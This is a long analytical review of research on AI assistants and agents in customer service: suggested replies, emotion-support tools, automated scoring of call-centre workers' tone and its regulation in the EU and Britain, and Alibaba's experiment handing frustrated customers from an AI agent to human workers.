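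Repeat complaints were harder to handle. One customer kept receiving the wrong meals because the company had opened a new fulfilment centre. The assistant helped the worker find the cause, and the worker offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Harvard Business School AI Institute says that sentiment barely improved in such chats. However, the figures in the appendices imply a gain of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.32 for miscellaneous requests, a difference that could easily be chance. It is still reasonable to think that suggested replies help less when workers can't fix the underlying problem. This fits the result at Alibaba, where Ni and colleagues found no fall in repeat contacts because workers had no new power to fix anything.

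The assistant did worst when a chatbot had dealt with the customer first and failed to understand them. If the worker then replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved sentiment in these chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* cites this as evidence that AI-assisted chat performs poorly when workers have to recover from an earlier failure.

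Workers may have noticed the problem. After a chatbot failure, they copied the assistant's suggestions word for word less often, by 1.8 percentage points. They may have trusted software less, or guessed that the customer was tired of it. One remedy in the appendices is for the company to delay the suggestions so that workers reply more slowly and seem human.

Zhang and Narayandas also used a language model to count how many of each worker's messages expressed sympathy, gave information or offered a solution. Workers sent more of all three kinds when they had the assistant, with the largest increase in sympathetic messages. When they controlled for these counts, the assistant's estimated effect on sentiment fell from 0.32 to 0.11 points. Sympathetic messages had the strongest link with happier customers, and solutions had the weakest. This appears to contradict Erik Brynjolfsson's view that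 customers at the software company were happier because workers solved their problems.

The contradiction may come from the labels. In one appendix example, a worker apologised twice because the delivery day could not be changed, and the language model labelled the message a solution. It also tended to count ordinary greetings as sympathy. Pleasant customers may also draw more sympathy from workers. The assistant clearly made workers sound more sympathetic, but there is only weak evidence that sympathy matters more to customers than a solution does.

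### How workers felt

At the end of each workday, workers recorded which channels they had worked in and rated their mood on a seven-point scale, which Zhang and Narayandas number from −3 (very unhappy) through 0 (neutral) to 3 (very happy). Email and phone workers also rated their moods so that the researchers could account for events that affected the whole company, such as a change in procedures.

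The assistant's estimated effect on workers' mood was −0.381 on average, but it differed between two groups. The effect was +2.079 for workers who did only chat. For those who worked in chat and at least one other channel, it was 3.196 lower, or about −1.1. When the researchers looked only at days spent in chat, the difference between the groups shrank to −0.563 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the mixed-channel workers' moods fell on the days when they worked without the assistant.

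An effect of +2.079 is hard to believe if it means points on the mood scale, because few changes at work affect people that much. An effect that size would take a worker from neutral to slightly above "happy". Since the scale stops at 3, the average chat-only worker would also have to start below 0.92.

The coefficients make more sense if they come from an ordered logit, a model for ranked answers that estimates changes in odds. A coefficient of 2.079 would then mean that the assistant made a chat-only worker's odds of rating a day above any given point on the scale eight times as high. A 50 per cent chance of at least a "somewhat happy" day would rise to 89 per cent for a chat-only worker and fall to about 25 per cent for a mixed-channel worker. Zhang and Narayandas mention an ordered logit for a related analysis of workers' experience, but the equation they print for mood is linear. The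 ordered logit seems more likely, and even then the effects are very large.

The effects on mood may be smaller than estimated, for several reasons. The text of the conference paper does not give the number of workers who rated their moods. If they were the same 138 chat workers, at least one of the two groups had no more than 69 people. The equation for mood also has no term for each worker's usual cheerfulness, although the analysis of customers does adjust for differences between workers. In a small group, a few cheerful people who got the assistant early could therefore raise the estimate.

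The company chose at random when workers got the assistant, but not which channels they worked in. Chat-only workers got it an average of 29 days earlier than mixed-channel workers, although this gap could be due to chance.

The result for mixed-channel workers has another problem. In their raw averages, Zhang and Narayandas count a day as one without AI if a worker who had the assistant spent it on email or the phone. If they used the same rule in the regression, those days were in the comparison group, and the −3.196 could not measure a drop in mood on them. Their conclusion is valid only if the regression used a different rule. It is fairly likely that the assistant made chat-only workers happier, but another study would need to confirm the harm to mixed-channel workers.

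Newer workers' moods improved more than experienced workers' did. The researchers estimate that a typical worker without the assistant needs more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a new recruit who has it. They suggest the assistant could therefore help companies keep new staff, many of whom leave within a year.

### Fewer bad days and fewer very good ones

The assistant also seemed to make workers' moods more moderate. Among days when workers did not feel "very happy", it doubled the odds that they felt at least neutral. But among days when they felt happy to some degree, the odds that they felt "very happy" fell by 62 per cent. If a worker had been very happy on half of their happy days before, that share would fall to about 28 per cent.

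Workers may still have had as many very happy days as before. In an invented example, a worker has 40 unhappy days, 20 mildly happy days and 20 very happy ones. The assistant makes her work easier, and 30 of the unhappy days become mildly happy. She still has 20 very happy days, but their share of her happy days falls from 50 to 29 per cent. A shift like this could account for the whole result.

Zhang and Narayandas give a different explanation, based partly on interviews in which workers said they found it rewarding to solve customers' problems. A worker who only clicks on a suggestion may wonder whether she or the software helped the customer, and get less satisfaction from the thanks. The researchers add that workers might have felt threatened by software that could do part of their job. A single question about happiness is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It would have helped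 to ask workers each day whether they felt they had helped anyone and whether they worried about being replaced.

The researchers suggest that using the assistant shifted the mixed-channel workers' reference point. People judge an experience partly by comparing it with what they are used to. A worker who has software draft her apologies on Monday has to find her own words on the phone on Tuesday. The phone work is no harder than before, but it feels worse by comparison. Workers described something like this in the interviews. The harm might disappear if the company offered similar help in every channel, or if workers got used to the difference. A company that tests an assistant in one channel and surveys only the workers there will miss the effect on other workers.

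### Tools aimed at feelings

The meal company introduced its assistant to improve service, and the change in workers' moods was a side effect. Care-Pilot, the 2024 assistant that Das Swain and colleagues built to help workers through rude chats, addresses workers' feelings directly. The researchers modeled it on a good coworker who takes a worker aside and helps her see the customer differently. That help is not always available, because many service workers are now at home and it is awkward to ask for comfort in the middle of an angry chat. Coworkers also sometimes take the customer's side.

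The team needed realistic rude customers but could not easily get companies' private chat records, so it had a language model play the customers, using complaints from Twitter as examples. If a customer wrote, "Is anybody there competent?", Care-Pilot might suggest that she was angry about three days of silence, not at the worker. This would give the worker a reason to feel less hurt, and something to say. A total of 259 service workers helped produce and judge the support messages. The judges found Care-Pilot's messages easier to relate to than those of human colleagues.

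A later paper, *Empathy on Demand* (2026), also found that people respond well to comfort from AI. It compared a language model's replies about verbal harassment with replies from human experts and non-experts. Participants felt more heard, more able to cope and better overall after reading the language model's replies. The advantage over the experts ranged from 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological study. But participants rated how they felt just after reading a reply, and a worker who gets the same kind of comfort from the same software ten times a day may stop finding it comforting.

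Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues (2020), in *Half human, half machine*, tested a simpler aid on real calls at two Dutch pension funds. Their software analysed the customer's voice every three seconds and showed the worker one of seven emoticons, each representing an emotion such as anger, fear or happiness, or no emotion. It gave no advice. The researchers reasoned that workers who spent less effort working out how a customer felt would have more left for improving the customer's mood. The software detected about two thirds of the emotions that experienced call-centre staff identified, and about two thirds of its labels matched theirs. Some employers use similar software to judge their workers, but here it was only an aid.

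Forty workers took 2,459 calls over four weeks, half of them at desks with the software. After each call, they rated their stress, their well-being and their efforts to change the customer's mood, using a single seven-point question for each. They also recorded the customer's main emotion at the start and end of the call.

| Workers' ratings after each call (1 to 7) | Without the aid | With the aid |
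|---|---|---|
| Effort to manage the customer's emotions | 3.19 | 4.87 |
| Success in managing them | 3.89 | 5.12 |
| Own stress | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Own well-being | 6.00 | 5.98 |

Workers with the software felt that they tried harder and succeeded more, but they felt no better overall. Henkel and colleagues argue that success made workers feel better, but the stress of using new software cancelled out this benefit. They expected the stress to fade with practice, leaving only the benefit. Four weeks was too short to test this, and the benefit could just as well fade once the emoticons were no longer new.

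The higher success ratings may also come from the emoticons. A worker who saw a smiling face at the end of a call had a reason to record that the customer was happy, even though the researchers had asked for the worker's own judgment. No independent listener checked these ratings against the calls. The workers were also hardly stressed to begin with, and fewer than 6 per cent of calls started with an angry customer. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the aid would do for someone who faces abuse every day.

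### Whether scripted sympathy spares workers anything

These three tools help with different parts of emotional labour. Henkel's aid draws the worker's attention to the customer's feelings, while Care-Pilot is meant to change the worker's own feelings. The meal company's assistant suggests replies regardless of how the worker feels.

A worker who sends those words without feeling them is still surface acting, though with less effort than on the phone. Workers may experience this gap between feeling and display more often, because the assistant led them to send more sympathetic messages.

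Some workers may not mind sending messages they don't feel when the words are plainly the company's. Most people can say "Have a nice day" to a stranger without feeling like frauds. Other workers may grow cynical, as Hochschild warned. The meal company's results fit both possibilities. Workers in chat had fewer bad days, but may have taken less pleasure in the good ones. Their daily ratings do not measure how often they were faking.

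Workers who care about wording may find that suggested expressions of sympathy cause more trouble than they save. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) examined a language model's suggestions for peer supporters, who help others through emotional difficulties. Some supporters found the suggestions useful as ideas, but wanted phrases drawn from experience and more control over the emotional tone. According to the study, such suggestions may shift the effort instead of reducing it, since supporters have to judge and rewrite them.

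Contact-centre workers would probably accept more of the suggestions than peer supporters, who have more reason to choose their words carefully. A ready-made apology is likely to be a relief when a worker is handling the twentieth late delivery of the day, but clicking on one may feel much worse when a customer is cancelling her husband's meals because he has died. Researchers could test this by giving some workers suggestions only about facts and refunds and others only expressions of sympathy, then asking both groups each day how much they had faked their feelings and whether they had helped anyone.

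## Software that scores the tone of calls in British call centres

The assistants at the software company, the meal-delivery company and Alibaba helped workers during conversations with customers. Many British call centres also use AI to assess the conversation afterwards, and union representatives report that the results can affect pay. Employers have long told workers to sound sympathetic, but software can check every call, while supervisors had time to check only a few.

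### How a call gets its score

Speech-recognition software turns a recording of the call into a transcript showing who said what. To score the tone, another program then analyses the words, the sound of the voices, or both.

The simplest analysis of words looks for set phrases. Burger King is piloting a headset assistant in American restaurants that detects "please" and "thank you", according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Sentiment analysis goes further and rates a passage as positive, negative or neutral. A large language model can also answer a list of questions about the transcript, such as whether the worker checked the caller's identity or acknowledged a bereavement.

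Software judges the sound of a voice by measuring features such as pitch, volume and speed. EPIC, an American privacy group, explains that emotion recognition systems compare these features with those in a large set of examples. A loud, fast voice may match the examples of anger even if the speaker is only trying to be heard on a bad line.

The software then combines the results into a score. An employer might, for example, have 50 criteria and a pass mark of 85 per cent. A worker who meets 42 of them scores 84 per cent and fails, perhaps because he didn't apologise to a customer who had no complaint. His manager might use the score to choose a call for coaching, set his bonus or justify a warning.

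Sentiment is a poor measure of a worker's skill if the software rates the whole conversation. Workers on the cancellations line would probably score worse than those who open new accounts, however skilled they were. Even with an ideal worker, the transcript of the router call would have been full of complaints and apologies. A fair comparison would have to be between workers who take similar calls.

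A supervisor who samples a few calls makes a different kind of mistake, because the result depends on which calls are picked. Suppose a worker takes 400 calls a month and handles 10 per cent of them badly. If the supervisor listens to four at random, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one will be bad, so roughly a third of workers of exactly this standard will get a poor report each month and the rest a clean one. Scoring all 400 calls removes nearly all of this chance variation.

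The software can make errors that always affect the same people. If it wrongly fails 5 per cent of a worker's calls because of her accent, she gets about 20 undeserved fails every month, while a colleague with a more familiar accent gets none.

### Reports from telecoms and finance workers

The best recent evidence from Britain comes from Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. They surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of workers had their voices constantly recorded. Pannini and Benassi write that this typically includes sentiment analysis but give no separate figure for it, so the share of workers subject to it is probably lower. Their short article does not explain how they recruited the survey's respondents. If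 they recruited through unions, workers with grievances may be over-represented.

Some workers' performance scores dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers typically told staff that it analysed only the technical content of calls, but many of the union representatives were concerned that it might also judge tone. Many also suggested that it could penalise certain accents or put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Even a system that analyses only transcripts could penalise certain accents, because it depends on speech recognition, which tends to make more mistakes with accents that are rare in its training data.

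According to the representatives, sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent. Someone whose bonus is normally £200 a month could lose up to £80, which is serious in a low-paid job, though far less than 40 per cent of the worker's wage. The 40 per cent figure comes from interviews, not payroll records.

Workers seemed less hostile to the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In some call centres they could ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, but in others this was hard to arrange. Many managers also had little idea how the software arrived at its scores, so they could listen to a call and disagree with the result but could not tell the worker what to do differently next time.

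Call centres with a good review process may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the process may explain only part of the benefit. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) suggests that management matters a great deal. It draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with 34 workers, 22 in Britain at BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. Many found the monitoring intrusive, but they often blamed the way managers used it more than the technology. BT workers contrasted lenient managers with micromanagers who used the figures to push people out.

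Employers in Pannini and Benassi's study often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which left workers little influence over how it was used in pay or discipline. Many workers may not know that they can object. The Communication Workers Union's web page *T&FS* reports a 2024 survey of its telecoms and finance members in which 79.3 per cent were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it. Unions can sometimes negotiate firmer protection than a review. According to Canada's DeGroote School of Business, some managers are not allowed to use performance data to discipline workers.

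### Co-op Legal Services

In October 2026 the Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, was using AI to score calls about wills, probate and estates, including calls from people who had recently lost a relative. Rose (2026) writes in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that the system comes from OpenAI and assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. Managers receive pass and fail scores and use them to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK reports that the monitoring began a couple of months before the Guardian's report and affects dozens of staff. The company uses the data partly to find ways of selling more.

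A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". One employee told the Guardian that it felt different from having someone occasionally listen in for compliance, because it covered every word.

In its defence, Co-op says that reviewing all conversations helps it keep standards consistently high and give staff better-informed coaching. It describes the system as a support tool that does not make decisions and that helps keep empathy at the heart of the service. Rose reports that the company had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no criticism of it. This is weak evidence after a couple of months, but the whistleblower may not speak for most colleagues either.

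Using the data for sales complicates the defence. A worker who hears a widow crying may reasonably decide not to mention another service. If any of the criteria reward selling, she will lose points for being tactful.

### Acting for a score

Workers can earn points for sympathy by surface acting, and several features of scoring may encourage this. Scoring makes every kind word a requirement, even those a worker would have offered freely, and von Gilsa and colleagues linked such requirements to more surface acting.

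When a supervisor samples four calls a month, a worker who has just taken ten minutes of abuse can be merely civil to the next customer, and probably nobody at the company will notice. If software scores every call, she loses points unless she immediately sounds warm again. A long list of criteria also gives her more to remember while a customer is shouting at her.

The interviews by Dencik and colleagues contain hints of this pressure. Eva, who worked for Teleperformance in Greece, said she was told that she had not been very empathic and that she should lower her voice and speak faster. Her colleague Luca felt that his job was to "please the system" and not to help the caller. Workers' bonuses there depended on statistics and two evaluations a week. Supervisors at these companies still listened to calls themselves, so employers can tie pay to sympathy without AI, but software makes it cheaper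 to do so on every call.

Neither Dencik and colleagues nor Pannini and Benassi measured surface acting, so the link remains a reasonable prediction. *Every click is monitored*, in The Australia Today, describes an Australian union's survey in which more than half the respondents felt that monitoring harmed their well-being. But they were finance workers describing monitoring in general, not tone scores.

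The effect on workers probably depends on what the software scores. In Grandey and Gabriel's review, strain was more strongly associated with having to hide negative emotions than with having to show positive ones. Penalising a trace of irritation may therefore do more harm than rewarding a friendly greeting, which may do little.

### How scoring could help workers

Workers also have reasons to want automatic scoring. A common standard could protect them from a supervisor with favourites. Rhys, who worked at BT, told Dencik and colleagues that managers kept changing what they monitored, and that a bored one might pick a new statistic. Scoring could also show within days that a recruit is struggling with angry callers, while a supervisor who hears four calls a month may not find out until the recruit resigns. If a customer makes an unfair complaint, a worker with hundreds of well-scored calls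 can cite those scores in their defence.

The software may be most useful for finding problems with the service. Pannini and Benassi note that analysing so many calls makes recurring problems easier to identify. In the router example, the software might have shown that dozens of customers were ringing about returns missing from the warehouse's list. Correcting the list would have spared workers those angry calls, and finding the error would not have required scoring individual workers. In *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar approach to monitoring workers' devices, using combined reports that show trends without identifying individuals.

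These benefits are plausible, but neither Co-op's public defence nor Pannini and Benassi's article includes figures showing that scoring has improved service or kept new staff in their jobs.

### The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which includes features of a person's voice, their facial expressions and the way they type. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they discuss call centres specifically.

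| Use of AI | Position in the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Tracking workers' anger through their voices | Banned |
| Inferring workers' emotions for personal training only | Allowed if the results do not reach human resources staff and have no effect on assessment, promotion or the working relationship |
| Tracking customers' anger through their voices | Not banned |
| Inferring emotions from written text | Not banned |
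| Detecting workers' burnout or general stress from biometric data | Banned, even to protect their well-being |

The allowance for training is narrow and does not appear in the text of the Act. An employer relying on it would have to keep the results from anyone who decides a worker's pay or promotion, which is difficult when the same manager coaches and assesses her.

The treatment of text matters more for call scoring. The Commission's example is software that judges the tone of an article, not a phone call. But a transcript leaves out pitch and volume, so the ban probably doesn't cover a program that analyses only the transcript, even though the words were spoken. It does cover a program that also uses pitch to infer the worker's emotions. The ban could therefore apply to only one of two programs that give a worker the same low score for the same call.

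Some cases are still uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether the ban covers a tool meant mainly for transcription that can also infer emotions. It also points to a disagreement over what counts as biometric data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the term to data that can identify a particular person, but the Commission uses a broader definition for the AI Act. If courts preferred the narrower definition, much voice analysis could fall outside the ban.

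The GDPR can restrict voice analysis even without the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so its decision did not depend on the definition of biometric data.

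In *EU AI Act Shock*, Scott (2026) complained in April that vendors were still offering call centres "wellbeing" dashboards, which infer workers' emotions from their voices and put emoji faces beside their names. The emoticons that Henkel and colleagues tested at Dutch pension funds showed customers' emotions, so the Act's ban would not cover them. However, the Act requires employers to tell customers about such a system, and these transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

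Scoring that the ban does not cover will later face other requirements, such as human oversight, because the Act treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment left the ban on inferring workers' emotions in place.

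### The law in Britain

The EU's ban does not protect a British worker whose British employer scores her calls. Britain has no AI-specific legislation and leaves regulators in each sector to apply general principles. Pannini and Benassi want Britain to require meaningful human oversight.

The ICO (2023) told employers that data protection law does not prevent monitoring, but that monitoring must be necessary and proportionate and respect workers' rights. In its detailed guidance, the regulator considers it "not usually proportionate" to monitor or record the content of all calls. It accepts monitoring for training and quality control, and gives the example of a customer service call centre that informs its workers and customers. It also accepts that some finance companies must record calls under their regulator's rules, provided they record only what those rules require, though a duty to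 record calls does not itself require a company to score them.

This leaves room for disagreement. Co-op can argue that it needs to score every call to keep quality consistent, and a worker could reply that a sample used to be enough. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act.

British law also lets people contest a significant decision that a computer has made without meaningful human involvement, and ask for a person to review it. This rule would not cover Co-op's system as long as managers really make the decisions. A worker whose bonus falls automatically after a low score would have a stronger claim.

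## Handing frustrated customers from AI to people at Alibaba

In August 2024 Alibaba let an AI agent answer some of Taobao's customers by itself, while a worker supervised and could take over. The agent saved time, but customers gave its chats lower ratings. When workers took over because a request was too hard for the agent, they did as well as if they had handled the whole chat, but the results were much worse when they took over because a customer was frustrated. Yiwei Wang, Chuan Zhu and colleagues report the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

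In 2024, about 38,000 remote gig workers answered Taobao's customers. Alibaba paid them for each chat they resolved and multiplied the total by a factor based on the quality of their service. Earlier that year, it had tested an assistant that suggested replies to some of these workers. The new AI agent wrote to customers directly and could take steps to settle their problems.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to continue without it. The trial lasted 17 days, and the researchers also used records from the two weeks before it. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8 per cent were standard enough for the agent. More than half of the standard chats were about payments.

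### From arrival to takeover

Software classified each chat as it arrived. Workers handled non-standard requests themselves, as before. Standard requests went to the AI agent, with one worker responsible for the outcome of each. The agent used the customer's orders and earlier chats to guess the problem, asked questions to narrow it down, and then followed Alibaba's standard procedure for that problem.

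The researchers give a translated example in which a customer said hello and the AI agent asked whether she wanted to know why a transaction had closed. Her actual problem was that she had paid 653 yuan and been refunded only 598. The agent apologised, and she sent a screenshot. It replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue, which would have answered a customer whose refund was missing, but hers was too small. A worker then took over, checked the order number and found that her refund request had left out a service fee. He refunded the rest, and she thanked him twice.

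Two programs monitored every chat the agent handled. One checked for signs that the customer now wanted something the agent couldn't do, and passed those chats to the worker in what the researchers call a technical escalation. The other checked for frustration and other negative feelings, and its alerts led to emotional escalations. Some of these customers were less angry than suspicious about who or what was answering them. The worker could also watch the agent's chats on a separate screen and step in without waiting for an alert. A worker who took over a chat had to finish it.

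### Faster chats and lower ratings

Alibaba's software labelled standard requests in both groups, so the researchers could compare the agent's chats with similar ones that workers handled alone. Standard chats with the agent were about 15 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale, a large drop given the average rating of 3.57.

The effect on repeat contacts is less clear. Across all chats, 43 per cent of customers came back about the same problem within seven days. For standard chats, the agent raised this share by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the increase could be due to chance. An hourly analysis, instead of a daily one, gave a statistically significant estimate of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

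The same workers did better in their other chats, which became 1.8 per cent shorter and received ratings 0.091 points higher. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed some of the workers' attention. Workers still had about three chats open at a time, but they switched away from the other chats less often. The average time they spent away from each one, more than 200 seconds, also fell by six seconds. That seems a small change to account for the whole improvement in ratings.

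Pay may be part of the explanation. Alibaba kept the quality bonus for non-standard chats but paid a flat amount for each standard one, whether the worker or the AI agent resolved it. Workers who could leave standard chats to the agent therefore had a good reason to concentrate on the non-standard ones, where quality affected their pay.

Across all chats, service became about 3 per cent faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. This result depends on the AI agent handling only a small share of chats. If its effects stayed the same, the losses in the chats it handled would cancel out the gains in the others once its share reached about 18 per cent. The true threshold could be higher, because an agent that handled more chats would also free more of the workers' attention.

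### Four ways a chat could end

The researchers then divided the agent's chats by what happened in them and matched each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length of the chat | Repeat contacts | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
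| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 percentage points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The paper gives different figures for some of these changes in length, such as 40.8 per cent longer for emotional escalations and 64.6 per cent shorter for chats with no escalation. These figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when the change is small. The table shows them converted to actual percentages. The 15 per cent figure for all standard chats is also converted, from the paper's 16.8.

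In technical escalations, the largest group, customers waited longer but were as satisfied as if a worker had answered from the beginning. The refund chat is an example of how this can happen. The customer stayed fairly calm, and the worker had the power to pay her.

Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure in the table. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, calls this the paper's key finding. But there were few of these chats. Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats suggests that emotional escalations account for less than a fifth of the total fall in ratings, and that about two thirds comes from chats the AI agent finished alone.

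Those chats were also the only ones that saved any time, so Alibaba's gain in speed and most of its loss in ratings came from the same conversations. Customers did not come back more often after them, so the researchers suspect that people disliked how the agent communicated, although some may have given up. A company that focuses on improving handoffs to people would leave most of the loss in ratings unaddressed.

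### Customers who would have been angry anyway

The researchers' comparison may make the poor results of emotional escalations look worse than they were. They matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the topic, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. This accounts for customers who arrived angry but not for those who became angry later.

Suppose 100 customers begin with the same calm question about a payment, and nine of them are not entitled to the money they want. Those nine will be annoyed whoever tells them. If the AI agent tells them, the monitoring program detects their frustration and puts them in the emotional group. The matching then pairs them with chats in the other group that began the same way, but only about nine in 100 of those will involve a customer who gets bad news. The emotional escalations would therefore have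 much lower ratings than their matches even if the agent and the worker had done nothing wrong.

The fall of 0.93 points therefore has at least three possible causes: customers who would have been unhappy anyway, mistakes by the agent, and poor recoveries by workers. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed. If Alibaba had run the frustration monitor silently on the other group's chats, the researchers could have compared frustrated customers who started with the agent to equally frustrated customers who spoke only to a worker.

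The same problem makes the result for chats without an escalation more convincing. Nothing in these chats led the programs or the worker to intervene, so they should have been easier than average and earned higher ratings than their matches. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, which is hard to explain unless many people disliked dealing with the agent.

### How hard workers tried

Wang and colleagues also looked at what workers did after taking over. They used a language model to score how much workers asked for relevant information, offered workable solutions, took the initiative and showed empathy.

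| After the worker took over | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
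| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The researchers conclude that workers made much less effort with frustrated customers, but "much" seems too strong for most of these measures. Workers sent about one message fewer and took about a second longer to reply than after a technical escalation. The difference in initiative is larger.

The paper also reports that workers accounted for only 43 per cent of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65 per cent in technical ones. This share is a poor measure of effort, because workers who join a conversation later will have a smaller share of it however hard they work. They may also have fewer questions left to ask. The averages imply that the AI agent had already had roughly seven exchanges with a customer before an emotional escalation, and only about three before a technical one.

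These figures are simple averages, and the researchers did not match the chats before comparing them. If frustrated customers more often wanted something Alibaba's rules did not allow, workers would have had fewer solutions to offer. Workers probably tried a little less, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

Workers showed about the same amount of empathy after every kind of takeover, and it was not high. It averaged 1.7 on a scale where 1 is a mechanical reply and 2 is general sympathy of the kind found in a template, which suggests that many customers got a stock phrase. Such phrases take almost no effort to send, so a worker could keep sounding sympathetic while doing less about the problem. Some of this sympathy was probably surface acting, but the transcripts cannot show how much.

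### Learned helplessness or a sensible choice

The researchers explain the lower effort with the idea of learned helplessness, which comes from experiments in the 1960s in which dogs received electric shocks they could not escape. When escape later became possible, many of the dogs did not try. Similarly, workers who have often failed to calm angry customers may stop trying, even with customers they could win back. Lu told the Tuck School of Business that workers know how difficult it is to reverse a bad experience, so they put in less effort.

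The workers can't have learned this from the experiment alone. The 302 supervisors received 972 emotional escalations in 17 days, about three each. They had been in the job for a year on average and had certainly met angry customers before, but that experience didn't involve the AI agent.

Helplessness should also spread to tasks where effort would help, but these workers' ratings in their other chats went up during the trial, so they had clearly not given up on customers in general. A more direct test would compare how hard each worker tried before and after she failed to help a frustrated customer, and whether her next easy chat suffered too. The researchers had detailed records of every chat but do not report such a test.

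A worker could also have reasonably decided to spend her time on other customers who were waiting. Alibaba paid her the same for a standard chat whether she sent one message or twenty, and a good rating would not have increased her bonus. The same pay rule applied to technical escalations, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. But if extra effort earns nothing, a worker has the least reason to make it with a customer who is unpleasant and unlikely to be satisfied.

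Alibaba could extend the quality bonus to these chats and see whether workers try harder. But a bonus based on customers' ratings would penalize workers for the AI agent's mistakes. A fairer bonus would compare each worker only with others who took over from the AI at a similar point in the chat.

Research suggests that workers who handle a chat from start to finish do not usually write less when customers are frustrated. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) found that customers' negative emotions made workers' replies slower but longer, and that workers needed more messages to complete the request. The researchers compared messages within the same request, so the results do not simply reflect angry customers having harder problems.

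Workers may feel more responsible for a customer they have dealt with from the start than for one they take over from a machine. If so, the handover explains Alibaba's results more than anger does, and a worker who took over from a colleague might behave the same way.

### When to hand over

Emotional escalations usually came late in a chat, after the customer's mood had been worsening for some time. Workers who acted without an alert stepped in much earlier, and ratings fell less. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should bring people in sooner.

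This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. A monitor that looks for frustration cannot react until the customer shows some, so its alerts will tend to come late and involve unhappy people. The researchers read the transcripts as showing that workers stepped in for technical as well as emotional reasons, so some of their customers might not have lost their temper even if no one had stepped in. To measure the effect of timing, Alibaba would have to make the monitor more sensitive for a random half of chats.

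Other research gives some support to earlier handovers. Yu-Shan Huang and Professor Dootson studied what happens after a chatbot fails. Customers were more likely to become aggressive when they were told late in the conversation that a person was available, according to QUT, an Australian university. Being offered help that late may make them wonder why they had to struggle with the software first.

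With earlier handovers, Alibaba would save less time, because only the chats without an escalation were shorter. A more sensitive monitor would also interrupt chats that would have ended well, and mild frustration is hard to detect. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that asks customers about their problem and sends them to the right team. More than 90 per cent of its handovers to people were correct, and it made more than 90 per cent of the handovers it should have made. But automated ratings of subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration agreed with human ratings only about 60 per cent of the time.

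The customer also has to realise that a person has taken over. Very quick replies made this harder at the meal-delivery company. Alibaba's researchers treat slow replies as a sign that workers had lost interest, but a slightly slower reply that mentions what the customer has already said might reassure her.

### Specialist rescuers or mixed roles

Alibaba's supervisors watched the agent while dealing with their own customers. Wang and colleagues consider an alternative in which some workers only supervise the agent and take over its chats.

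Specialists could watch more closely and notice trouble sooner, and they might get better at calming people down. But they would no longer handle ordinary problems from start to finish and could gradually forget how to solve them. That would make them worse at the technical escalations that people now handle well. The researchers also worry that constant contact with frustrated customers would exhaust the specialists. "Who wants that?" Lu asked, and suggested extra training, incentives and recognition.

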